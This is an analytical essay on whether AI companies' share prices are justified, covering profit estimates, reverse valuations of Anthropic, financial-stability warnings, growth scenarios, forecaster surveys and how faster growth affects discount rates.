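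The gap then widened. Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026), published in July, raised the baseline estimate of future profits to $9 trillion, but by then AI-related companies had gained about $27 trillion in value. In seven months their value had risen by $8 trillion and the estimate by $1 trillion. Wilson and Chang wrote that reconciling the two figures was still possible but required "increasingly optimistic assumptions".

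Share prices can also move much faster than estimates of productivity. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value, nearly half of Goldman's baseline, before prices partly rebounded.

### How investors can count too much profit

Wilson and Chang suggested two mistakes that could produce such a gap. One, which they called the fallacy of aggregation, resembles Cornell and Damodaran's big market delusion, in which investors price every company as a winner. But the fallacy of aggregation covers suppliers and customers as well as rivals, since chip designers, cloud companies and model developers all have to share what users pay.

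Suppose a customer pays a developer $1 for AI, the developer pays a cloud company 50 cents for computing, and the cloud company pays a chip maker 25 cents. The three companies report $1.75 of revenue between them, but their combined profit has to come out of the customer's dollar. Anthropic's computing costs have fallen from more than 250% of its revenue to 48% (Damodaran 2026, *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*). If that share falls further because computing gets cheaper, Anthropic's shareholders will benefit partly at the expense of its suppliers' shareholders. An investor who expects developers' margins to widen while cloud companies and chip makers keep theirs may be counting the same money twice.

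The fallacy of extrapolation is the belief that a temporary rise in profits will last. If a company's yearly profit rises by $10 billion and investors value the company at 25 times profit, its value rises by $250 billion. But if competitors eliminate the extra profit after five years, that profit is worth only $38 billion at a discount rate of 10%.

Chip makers seem most exposed to this mistake. In August 2026 the economist Torsten Slok warned that AI profits were being "funded by investors rather than earned from customers" (Rogelberg 2026, *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense*). AI developers raise money from investors and spend it on computing, and part of it becomes chip makers' profit. That profit is real, but it will shrink if investors stop funding developers before revenue from customers can replace their money.

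In July, Wilson and Chang noted that profits had kept up with share prices, unlike at the end of the 1990s boom. They thought a "valuation bubble", in which prices run far ahead of profits, was less likely than it had been then. They were more worried about an "earnings bubble", in which prices look reasonable next to profits that are themselves temporary. Goldman had already considered an extreme case in September 2025. If the hyperscalers cut their investment to 2022 levels, this would remove 30% of the $1 trillion in sales growth the bank expected from S&P 500 companies the following year, Fortune (2025) reported. If investors also went back to the long-term growth forecasts of early 2023, the index's valuation multiple would drop by 15% to 20%.

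Model developers face a different threat, from cheap rivals. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites a report that DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, performed nearly as well as the best models at about a sixth of the cost of Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Damodaran writes that some companies had moved to cheaper open models by the third quarter of 2026, which was one reason Anthropic's growth slowed. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was still about twelve times its level a year earlier. Customers were still paying for the more expensive product, though cheap rivals may limit its price in future.

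### Working backwards from one company's price

Estimates for the whole economy cannot show whether a particular share is too expensive. For that, an analyst can start from the price and calculate what the company would have to earn to justify it, which is called a reverse valuation. If a company is worth V today, investors want a return of r a year for n years, and the shares will then sell at M times profit, the profit it needs by the end is

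V × (1 + r)ⁿ / M

Take a company worth $1.5 trillion, the value at which Anthropic listed, and suppose that it pays no dividends and issues no new shares. To return 10% a year for ten years, it must be worth $3.9 trillion at the end. If it then trades at 25 times profit, it needs a yearly profit of about $156 billion. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Yearly return investors want | Profit needed at 18 times profit | At 25 times | At 35 times |
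|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $180 billion | $130 billion | $93 billion |
| 10% | $216 billion | $156 billion | $111 billion |
| 12% | $259 billion | $186 billion | $133 billion |
| 15% | $337 billion | $243 billion | $173 billion |

A multiple of 18 is close to that of the S&P 500 in November 2026. A multiple of 35 after ten years would mean that investors still expected a lot of growth from a company that was already one of the most profitable in the world. If the number of shares grows by 3% a year, perhaps because the company pays its staff partly in shares, the $156 billion needed rises to $209 billion.

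Anthropic is far from any of these figures. It had revenue of $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. To earn $156 billion at a 30% profit margin, it would need revenue of about $520 billion, which means growing 23% a year for ten years. At its early December value of about $2.3 trillion, the required profit would be $239 billion.

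Damodaran's own reverse valuation is more demanding. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), he assumed a price of $2 trillion for Anthropic, a required return of 10% and an after-tax margin of 30%, which he considered generous. Anthropic would then need almost $1.2 trillion of revenue if the AI market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it takes 15. If shareholders receive nothing in the meantime, these figures imply that Anthropic will eventually sell for about 14 times its profit. That is a reasonable multiple for a company that has finished growing quickly, but the required revenue depends heavily on it. At 25 times profit, the ten-year figure would be only about $690 billion.

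Goldman Sachs told a prospective investor that Anthropic's revenue would reach $136 billion in 2027 and more than $600 billion in 2030, according to a social-media post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (2026). At a 30% margin, $600 billion of revenue would produce $180 billion of profit, more than the $156 billion Anthropic needs and six years ahead of schedule. Goldman was the lead bank on the share sale, so it had a reason to be optimistic. Its forecast is also in some tension with its own analysts' warning about adding up forecasts for individual companies.

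Analysts outside the deal valued Anthropic closer to the listing price. Harrison Rolfes of the research company PitchBook estimated that it was worth $1.42 trillion, or $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue failed to keep up. *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion* (Khan 2026) gives the higher estimate made by Morningstar, an investment research company. So the listing price was defensible on ordinary assumptions about future profits. But the December price was about 35% above even Khan's central estimate.

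### What the whole industry would have to earn

Damodaran repeated the exercise for all companies selling AI products and services. He assumed a combined value of $5 trillion, which he thought was probably too low, and an average margin of 20%. To justify that value, the companies would need yearly revenue of $5 trillion in ten years, or more than $8 trillion if it took 15 years. If world output, now about $120 trillion a year, grows by 4% a year, $5 trillion will be just under 3% of it in ten years.

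*从故事到估值*, a commentary published by Wallstreetcn in mid-2026, models the hyperscalers' AI operations and the main AI developers as one business, worth $5.5 trillion at market prices. The business first builds its data centres, then earns little while it waits for demand and replaces worn-out equipment, until revenue jumps to a permanently higher level. If its revenue eventually matches the world's spending on electricity and it is as profitable as software, the business could be worth about twice its market price. If it is only as profitable as a utility, shareholders could lose nearly everything. The commentator argues that hardly any industry has ever been both as large as electricity and as profitable as software.

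The results depend heavily on how long chips last. Suppose each dollar of equipment brings in a dollar of revenue a year, with 50 cents left after running costs. If the equipment lasts four years, replacing it takes 25 cents a year and leaves 25 cents of profit before tax. If it lasts three years, replacing it takes 33 cents and leaves 17, a third less. In the Wallstreetcn model, cutting the life of the equipment from four years to a little over three removes about 70% of the value in the middle scenario. Chips can also become uneconomic before they break, because newer chips do the same work with less power.

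Margins matter just as much. If competition leaves only 35 cents after running costs instead of 50, equipment that lasts four years earns 10 cents of profit before tax on each dollar spent on it. That would barely satisfy investors who want a return of 8% or 10%, and the business would be worth little more than the cost of its equipment.

Delay is less damaging in this model. Each extra year of delay reduces the value of the business by $0.3 trillion to $0.8 trillion, or at most about 15% of its market price. Each extra percentage point of world output that AI earns adds between $0.9 trillion and $4 trillion. If the jump in demand never comes, the business would need revenue of about 0.6% of world output to cover its costs, and it would then be worth far less than $5.5 trillion. These valuations depend on one commentator's assumptions. Comparing them is more useful, because it shows that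 short-lived chips and thin margins threaten the case for today's prices more than a delay of a year or two does.

### Warnings from the Bank of England

A delay in profits is much more dangerous for companies that have borrowed, because lenders, unlike shareholders, expect payment on fixed dates. Anthropic has similarly promised to pay $447.5 billion for computing and infrastructure before the end of 2030, however quickly its revenue grows.

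Debt was the main concern about AI in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. The report described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was now more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when a supplier invests in its own customer, as Nvidia and Google did when they bought shares in Anthropic. The Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank estimated that their debts and other commitments, including some off their balance sheets, exceeded $4 trillion. These could come under strain if investors lowered their forecasts of AI revenue.

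The Bank of England had been warning about AI share prices for over a year. In December 2025 it called AI companies' valuations "particularly stretched" (BBC, *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*), and by July 2026 it considered them "more stretched" (AJ Bell, *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*, 2026). But its staff had also accepted in *All chips in!* (2025) that AI could change the economy enough to justify the prices, though they considered this uncertain.

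These warnings are weak evidence that AI shares are overpriced. A central bank has to prepare for unlikely disasters, so it would be right to warn about a crash with only a one in five chance. The Bank's figures on debt are more informative because they help explain how a modest disappointment about AI profits could cause a large fall in prices. Funds that have borrowed to buy shares may have to sell when prices drop, and the Bank found that some hedge funds had already amplified recent falls in this way.

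### How firm the limit is

Goldman's comparison is inexact because the two totals measure different things. The $27 trillion includes gains unrelated to AI, since the hyperscalers also sell advertising, office software and groceries, and shares normally rise over time. A group of companies worth $10 trillion in November 2022 would have gained about $3 trillion by July 2026 if it had grown at 8% a year. The $8 trillion estimate covers productivity gains in the United States, but US companies also earn money abroad. investingLive (2025) notes that the estimate leaves out cross-border profits and profits from entirely new kinds of business.

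AI companies could also gain by taking profits from other companies. If an AI agent replaces accounting software, the AI developer's profit may rise and the software company's may fall without any change in the country's total output. The rise in AI shares would then be justified, but shareholders in other companies would lose money.

Other omissions make the limit too high. The $8 trillion is income for all owners of capital, including banks, shops and factories that use AI to cut their costs. AI companies would have to capture all of it to justify even a gain of $8 trillion. The cost of investment in data centres and chips also has to come out of this income. Wilson and Chang say the most credible defence of high prices is that AI companies will keep an unusually large part of the profits, but they doubt that barriers to competition are strong enough to guarantee this.

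The choice of when to stop counting may matter more than any of these. The extra income is worth $7.7 trillion in the simplified calculation, which stops after 12 years, but $17 trillion if it continues forever at the level it has reached by then. Stopping after 10 to 15 years makes sense only if the extra profits will have largely disappeared by that point.

The same calculation gives much higher limits if AI raises growth by more than 1.5 points, or if more of the gain goes to capital. The totals below still stop after 12 years:

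| Extra growth each year for ten years | 40% of the gain goes to capital | 60% goes to capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | $7.7 trillion | $11.6 trillion |
| 3 points | $16 trillion | $24 trillion |
| 10 points | $68 trillion | $102 trillion |

Capital's share could rise if AI does work that companies now pay people to do. With 3 points of extra growth and 60% going to capital, the limit is just under the $27 trillion that AI companies had gained by July. Three extra points would be a remarkable boom, but still far less than the 10 points in the last row, which is closer to what people mean by transformative AI.

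Very fast growth would probably also raise interest rates. If the discount rate rose from 8% to 15%, the $68 trillion would fall to $42 trillion, which is still more than four times Goldman's latest baseline.

Goldman's calculation assumes an ordinary productivity boom, so it cannot show that investors are wrong to expect transformative AI. But it does mean that people who expect only such a boom and still think AI shares are cheap have to explain why AI companies will keep most of the gains, or why those gains will last much longer than Goldman's estimate allows.

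## The case that investors underestimate advanced AI

Goldman Sachs assumed that AI would make workers more productive. People who think AI shares are too cheap usually go further and expect AI to be able to do most of the mental work people do now. The money at stake is then a large part of the world's wages, which total about $60 trillion a year if workers receive half of the world's $120 trillion annual output.

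Suppose that ten years from now AI companies keep a twentieth of that amount, or $3 trillion a year, as profit. At 18 times profit they would be worth $54 trillion, which is about $21 trillion today at a discount rate of 10%. An investor who gives this outcome a 25% chance should add about $5 trillion to the value of AI companies. A valuation model that forecasts a few years of profit and then assumes steady growth will usually add nothing for this possibility.

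However, prices may already include that $5 trillion. AI-related companies had gained $27 trillion by July 2026, three times Goldman Sachs's estimate of the profits from an ordinary productivity boom. One explanation for the gap is that investors already give transformative AI a reasonable chance. Anyone who thinks investors still underestimate it has to argue that the chance or the profits are larger than they assume. It is also far from certain that listed companies would keep even a twentieth of the wage bill.

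### Who makes the argument, and what they own

Zvi Mowshowitz, whose post Dickens was answering, has argued for years that markets are slow to take advanced AI seriously. Writers on LessWrong, an online forum where many people expect AGI soon, often make the same case. Some point out that Nvidia's shares have repeatedly jumped after good quarterly results. They argue that investors who understood where AI was heading would have raised the price before the sales arrived. But ordinary uncertainty could produce the same pattern. An investor who thought AI had a one-in-four chance of succeeding should pay more for Nvidia after each good quarter, because each one is evidence that AI will succeed.

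Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the best-known bet that investors underestimate advanced AI. In 2024 he published "Situational Awareness", an essay predicting very fast AI progress, and started a hedge fund of the same name. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) put the fund's stake in Anthropic at about $5 billion shortly before the company listed.

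The heads of AI companies make large claims too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects whole classes of jobs to disappear. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Altman would all benefit if investors came to agree with them. They may well be sincere, but their confidence is weak evidence without supporting facts.

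### The evidence from AI itself

AI has improved faster than many experts expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. In November 2026, 14 years before that date, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

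AI also does a growing share of AI development. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a company filing that Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If AI speeds up AI research, today's rate of progress could be a poor guide to the next few years.

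Anthropic's revenue also grew about twelvefold in a year, to $68 billion a year, but that was still only about a tenth of 1% of the world's wage bill. Two more years of growth at the same rate would bring it to about a sixth of the wage bill. That prospect excites optimists, but it also shows that growth this fast cannot continue for long.

Professional investors can read all of this as easily as anyone on LessWrong. The argument that they underestimate AI therefore also depends on the claim that they have not worked out how such abilities would affect the economy.

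### Three possible sizes of boom

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examines that question for the United States up to 2030. Anthropic's research institute published the paper in September, two months before the company sold shares to the public, though the economists write that it does not necessarily represent Anthropic's views.

In the model, the size of the boom depends mainly on how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it raises productivity when they do. In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of the economy's tasks and people use it for those tasks 60% of the time, so it is involved in 30% of the economy's work and more than doubles productivity there. In the modest scenario, AI can do a fifth of tasks, people use it for those tasks a fifth of the time, and it raises productivity by 35% when they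 do.

| United States, start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Income from capital compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Net return on capital (6.5% without AI) | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

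Without AI, US output in 2030 would be about $33 trillion, of which owners of capital would receive $13 trillion. AI adds $0.4 trillion a year to their income in the modest scenario, $2.5 trillion in the substantial one and almost $11 trillion in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues compare the substantial scenario to forecasts that banks and consultants made in 2023, including one by Goldman Sachs economists. Much of the dispute over AI shares is therefore about how likely the extreme scenario is, and Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for any of the scenarios.

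Most of the 81% rise in capital income is the return on new data centres and other equipment that someone must pay for, so it is not a forecast of what today's shareholders would gain. The extreme scenario has 56% more capital than an economy without AI, while the yearly return on each dollar of capital rises much less, from 6.5% to 8.3%. These figures also depend on how easily the economy can add capital. When the economists changed only this assumption, the extreme scenario's extra output ranged from 21% to 43%.

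Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in every scenario, because research still depends on physical work such as experiments. The economists consider this estimate a lower bound, since their model leaves out some ways AI research could speed itself up.

Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so ordinary growth figures in 2026 are poor evidence against the extreme scenario and no evidence for it. An investor who waits for official statistics to show which scenario is right may have to wait years.

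### Why a mispricing could last

If investors really do underestimate AI, better-informed buyers should eventually correct the price. There are several reasons why this could take a long time.

Investors learn most from events that happen often. The Federal Reserve normally decides on interest rates eight times a year, so a trader who forecasts its decisions badly soon finds out. AGI has never arrived, so no trader has a record of predicting it. If a firm hires people for their skill at forecasting interest rates or quarterly profits, there is little reason to expect it to forecast AGI well.

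Being right too early also pays badly. Suppose a share sells for $100 and an investor correctly believes it is worth $200. If everyone else agrees within a year, the investor's money doubles. If it takes ten years, the gain is only about 7% a year on top of the normal return, and the share could halve in the meantime. Fund managers whose clients judge them every quarter may not last that long. A manager who loses money on an unusual bet is also more likely to be fired than one who makes the same mistake as everyone else.

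Investors can also bet on AI with options, which give the right to buy at a fixed price until a certain date. The buyer cannot lose more than the option's price. But when interest rates are about 5% and a share index typically moves by 20% a year, a one-year option to buy the index at today's price costs about a tenth of the index's value. Someone who bought a new one every year for five years while the index stayed flat would spend half the index's value and get nothing back.

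Investors can borrow to make a larger bet without a fixed end date, but lenders can demand their money back when prices fall. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that informed investors who use other people's money may therefore have to sell when a share is cheapest, which weakens the pressure that is supposed to correct prices.

These obstacles explain why a small group of believers might fail to correct a price quickly, but not why pension funds and university endowments, which can wait for decades and need not borrow, would not buy underpriced AI shares. Many already own AI shares through index funds and could easily buy more. The most natural explanation is that they don't expect transformative AI, or think share prices already reflect it.

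### How flows of money move prices

Even if believers in transformative AI have little money, their trades may affect prices more than textbooks suggest. In *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021), Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated that moving a dollar from bonds into US shares raises the total value of the market by about five dollars. In a standard model, the effect would be close to zero because other investors would sell if the price rose slightly.

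In practice many investors follow fixed rules about how much of their money to keep in shares. Suppose all shares belong to funds that always keep 80% of their money in shares and 20% in bonds or cash. Together they hold $80 of shares and $20 of safe assets. Their clients then add $1, and the funds try to spend 80 cents of it on shares. But no fund wants to sell at the old price, so the price rises until the shares they already own make up 80% of their money again. The funds now have $21 of safe assets, which is 20% of the total only if the shares are worth $84. Trying to buy 80 cents' worth of shares has raised the value of all shares by $4, without any news about profits.

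The effect is weaker for a single company than for the whole market, because investors can easily swap one share for a similar one. For AI shares as a group, the effect is probably somewhere in between.

This finding can be used to argue that AI shares are too cheap, since it means that prices can stay far from fair value when few people with money hold the right opinion. It can equally be used to argue that there is a bubble, because prices can rise well above any reasonable forecast of profits if enthusiasm brings money into the market faster than fixed-rule investors will sell. Gabaix and Koijen therefore give a reason to trust prices less, but not to think that they are too low.

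### What early bets on AI have earned

Some people who think investors underestimate AI point to their own profits. Aschenbrenner's fund is the best-known example. It managed $1.5 billion in October 2025 (Sharon Goldman, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher...*, 2025). By June 2026 it had more than $20 billion and had gained over 1,000% after fees since its launch, according to unnamed people cited in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*. The fund reported a 439% return for the first half of 2026 (The Decoder, *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*).

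The fund nearly collapsed in July. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that it had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. With that much debt, a 20% to 25% fall in the value of its holdings would wipe out the fund's own money, and some of its main holdings fell by 30%. Banks demanded more collateral, so the fund sold shares to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders worked out what it owned and bet against it. Citadel, a much larger investment firm, eventually bought most of the fund's listed shares at more than 10% below the market price.

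Shares in the fund's portfolio rose when news of the sale came out, according to *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026). The companies' prospects had hardly changed that day, but traders no longer had to worry about a large forced seller. This is a small example of the price movements that Gabaix and Koijen describe.

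The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). By these figures, $100 invested in January would have become $539 by the end of June and about $189 by the end of September. If the June report of a 1,000% gain was right, a dollar invested at the launch in 2024 was still worth roughly $4. But most of the money was invested later. Someone who invested at the end of June had 35 cents left of each dollar three months later and needed a gain of 186% to break even. These figures exclude the fall in AI shares in October and the rise in Anthropic's shares after it listed.

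Borrowing increased the fund's gains but doesn't fully explain them. The fund held four or five dollars of shares for each dollar of its own money, so its shares only had to double for it to earn a return of about 439%. With the same borrowing, the S&P 500's 13.3% rise between January and 21 October would have produced a gain of only about 60%, so Aschenbrenner must have chosen shares that did far better than the market.

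He had also published his reasons beforehand, so his thesis deserves more credit than one fitted to the results later. He argued in the essay that demand for computing would be enormous and that electricity and chip factories would limit the supply. *Boy Wonder Leopold Aschenbrenner Blows Up His $45 Billion Situational Awareness Hedge Fund*, a post on an economics blog, describes how the fund bought shares in companies such as the memory maker SanDisk and the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy, and bet against software companies that AI might replace. It also bought shares in power companies and Bitcoin miners, as Sharon Goldman (2026) reports in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*.

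The fund correctly predicted a shortage of equipment for data centres. Companies could spend heavily on data centres in 2025 and 2026 whether or not AI later transforms the economy. The fund's gains therefore suggest that investors had underestimated that spending, but they are much weaker evidence about whether investors underestimate AGI.

Luck and survivorship are harder to rule out. Two years of results from one concentrated fund are a small sample, and journalists write about funds that grow from nothing to $20 billion but rarely about people who believed Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay and bought something else. A reader who responded to the essay by buying Nvidia, the obvious choice, would have done much worse than the Nasdaq by November 2026. A fair test would compare the results of everyone who had publicly bet on advanced AI by a certain date with those of a technology index carrying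 the same risk.

### What informed people outside markets expect

If investors had failed to think about advanced AI, people who study it carefully should expect much larger effects than the market does. Karger and colleagues tested something close to this with a survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 401 members of the public, and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey took about eight hours, and the researchers paid participants.

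Respondents forecast economic growth, then forecast it again under each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the programming jobs that would take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and can write a prize-winning book and negotiate its contract.

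| Median forecast of yearly US growth | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 if progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth of 2.5% is higher than most official and private forecasts, which were around 2%, but far from transformative. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth no faster than in the decades after the Second World War. The economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

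The survey results are the strongest argument against the claim that investors have overlooked something. The survey described the rapid scenario in detail and asked people what would follow, and most still expected modest effects. If investors think the same way, share prices reflect a common and considered opinion, though it could still be mistaken.

Karger and colleagues also asked why forecasts differed. About 84% of the spread in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from each person's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario was likely. These results suggest that the economists disagreed more about how AI would affect growth than about how capable it would become, the opposite of what the economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025.

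That 0.3% is small partly because the economists expected rapid progress to add only 0.8 percentage points to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But with so small an effect on growth, raising the chance from 6.7% to 20% adds just 0.1 points to the overall forecast. If rapid progress instead raised growth to 15%, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the same increase in probability would add 1.7 points.

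People who think investors underestimate AI mostly cite evidence of what AI can do, but the economists mainly doubt how much it would change the economy. Another mathematical proof or a better programming model may therefore not persuade the economists. A related panel gave the rapid scenario higher odds in February 2026, yet its economic forecasts were hardly different.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution wrote in *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) that the survey would remain the best available set of estimates for some time. But only about 3% of the 4,866 invited experts completed it. The researchers also acknowledge that the historical growth figures shown in the survey may have pulled forecasts towards past rates, and that respondents could picture quite different kinds of AI under the same scenario.

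People's growth forecasts seem to depend heavily on how a survey asks for them. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save, then entered the answers into their model. In the median result, output was 8.6% higher than without AI, which means average growth of roughly 3.7% a year over five years. The public in the other survey forecast 2.4% when asked about growth directly. Either people don't work out what their expectations about AI imply for the whole economy, or they expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

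### A forecaster who expected 32% growth

One of the superforecasters replied in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor. The writer gave rapid progress a 49% chance. In a related survey, the writer forecast US growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10% chance of growth below 11%.

The reply's main objection is that adoption was slow in the past because it depended on people. Established companies had to retrain staff and reorganize, and new ones had to hire. If AI can run most of a company, new companies could replace the old ones without waiting for them to adapt. Human-level AI would also act like very fast population growth, because companies could add workers as quickly as they could build computers and robots. The writer saw no sign that other respondents had considered this.

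The writer also suspected that AI company employees who expected small effects were more willing to spend a day on the survey, since only 30 of about 2,200 people on the industry list took part. That is possible, but it would not explain why the economists and superforecasters gave such similar answers.

The argument about new companies is a good one, since AI, unlike electricity, could start a business. It is less clear that the argument leads to 32%. Factories, power lines and permits would still take time, and governments might slow things further. The forecast also requires very fast growth to last for twenty years.

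Even a small chance of very fast growth matters for share prices, because fair prices depend on averages, while the survey's main results are medians. Growth of 2.5% a year would make the US economy 1.6 times as large after twenty years, while growth of 32% would make it about 260 times as large. If 37 superforecasters expected the lower figure and one expected the higher, the median would be 1.6 and the average more than 8. Shares would not rise in proportion, since interest rates would probably be much higher in the fast-growing economy. But an investor who uses only the median forecast ignores the 32% case, and even a 1% chance of it would more than double the expected size of the economy.

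## Whether transformative AI would raise share prices

Investors who expected more from AI would not necessarily pay more for AI shares, according to the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. People who think the shares are too expensive and people who think they are too cheap mostly assume that investors would. "Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines", the economists' 2023 post, argues that it is futile to look for a forecast about advanced AI in share prices, for four reasons. AI might kill the shareholders. The profits might not go to the companies that build it. Those companies might not have listed shares. And faster economic growth would raise the discount rate, which lowers the value of future profits.

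### Extinction, lost profits and private companies

Chow and colleagues consider extinction the most important problem. Suppose a share will be worth $300 if AI safely transforms the economy, $50 if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and nothing if AI kills everyone. Leaving discounting aside, an investor who sees an 18% chance of safe transformation and an 82% chance of an ordinary technology would pay $95. An investor who sees a 30% chance of safe transformation, a 10% chance of an ordinary technology and a 60% chance of extinction would pay the same price, despite thinking transformative AI is 90% likely.

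Few investors are that pessimistic. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), a longer version of the argument, cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. A 10% chance of extinction takes about a tenth off a share's value, which is less than Anthropic's shares fell in the week after they listed. If investors thought extinction likely enough, share prices could stay low even if they also thought transformative AI very likely, but the odds researchers usually give would not distort prices much.

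Even if AI goes well, shareholders may not get the profits. When Chow and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI had capped the profit its investors could earn. Other developers might sign a "windfall clause", a promise to give away profits above some threshold. A government might also nationalize a company that had built transformative AI. If the government took half the profits, the share in the example would be worth $150 instead of $300 after a successful transformation, even though AI would be just as powerful.

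Competition could have the same effect. Halperin told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic might leave them like Uber and Lyft, which make money but much less than Google or Apple. Investors may already worry about this when a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found signs that US technology shares closely tied to AI returned less around these releases than around releases of closed models, especially in 2023 and 2024. The data were too noisy to support much confidence in this result.

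The winners may also be private companies, whose shares the public cannot buy. If investors in 2023 had expected OpenAI to build transformative AI within a year, an index of listed companies might not have risen at all. Chow and colleagues give the example of an investor who bought car shares at the start of the twentieth century. That investor could not have bought shares in Ford, which was not founded until 1903. This objection weakened when Anthropic listed in November 2026, although OpenAI was still private.

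One reader replied that investors could already own part of OpenAI through Microsoft, which was about to invest $10 billion in it and, according to rumours, could get back at most $105 billion. Microsoft sold for about ten times its yearly revenue, so the reader multiplied $105 billion by ten and estimated that success could add $1 trillion, or about 60%, to Microsoft's value. Its shares rose by only about 1% when it announced the deal. But another reader pointed out that the $105 billion was a total, not a yearly amount. If Microsoft received it over ten years, the same method would add about $100 billion, or 6%, even if success were certain. Investors had also expected the deal, so the 1% rise is very weak evidence of how they rated OpenAI's chances.

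### How faster growth affects the discount rate

The argument about discount rates applies even if AI is safe and every company keeps its profits. Suppose everyone's consumption and every company's dividends grow at the same rate, g, forever. Interest gives people a reason to save instead of spending now. Part of the interest rate makes up for their impatience, ρ, and part makes up for their being richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them.

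The size of this second part depends on risk aversion, γ, which in a model this simple also measures how much people resist having more in some years than in others. If someone will consume 1% more next year, an extra dollar then is worth about γ% less to them. The interest rate that makes them willing to save is therefore

r = ρ + γg

As before, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between r and g, so its price-dividend ratio is

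P/D = 1/(r − g) = 1/(ρ + γg − g) = 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g)

Faster growth raises future dividends, but it also raises the rate at which investors discount them. If γ is 1, the two effects cancel. If γ is above 1, the discount rate rises by more and shares get cheaper relative to dividends. With ρ at 2%, the ratios are:

| Growth a year | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
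| 3% | 200 | 50 | 20 | 9.1 |
| 10% | no finite price | 50 | 8.3 | 3.1 |

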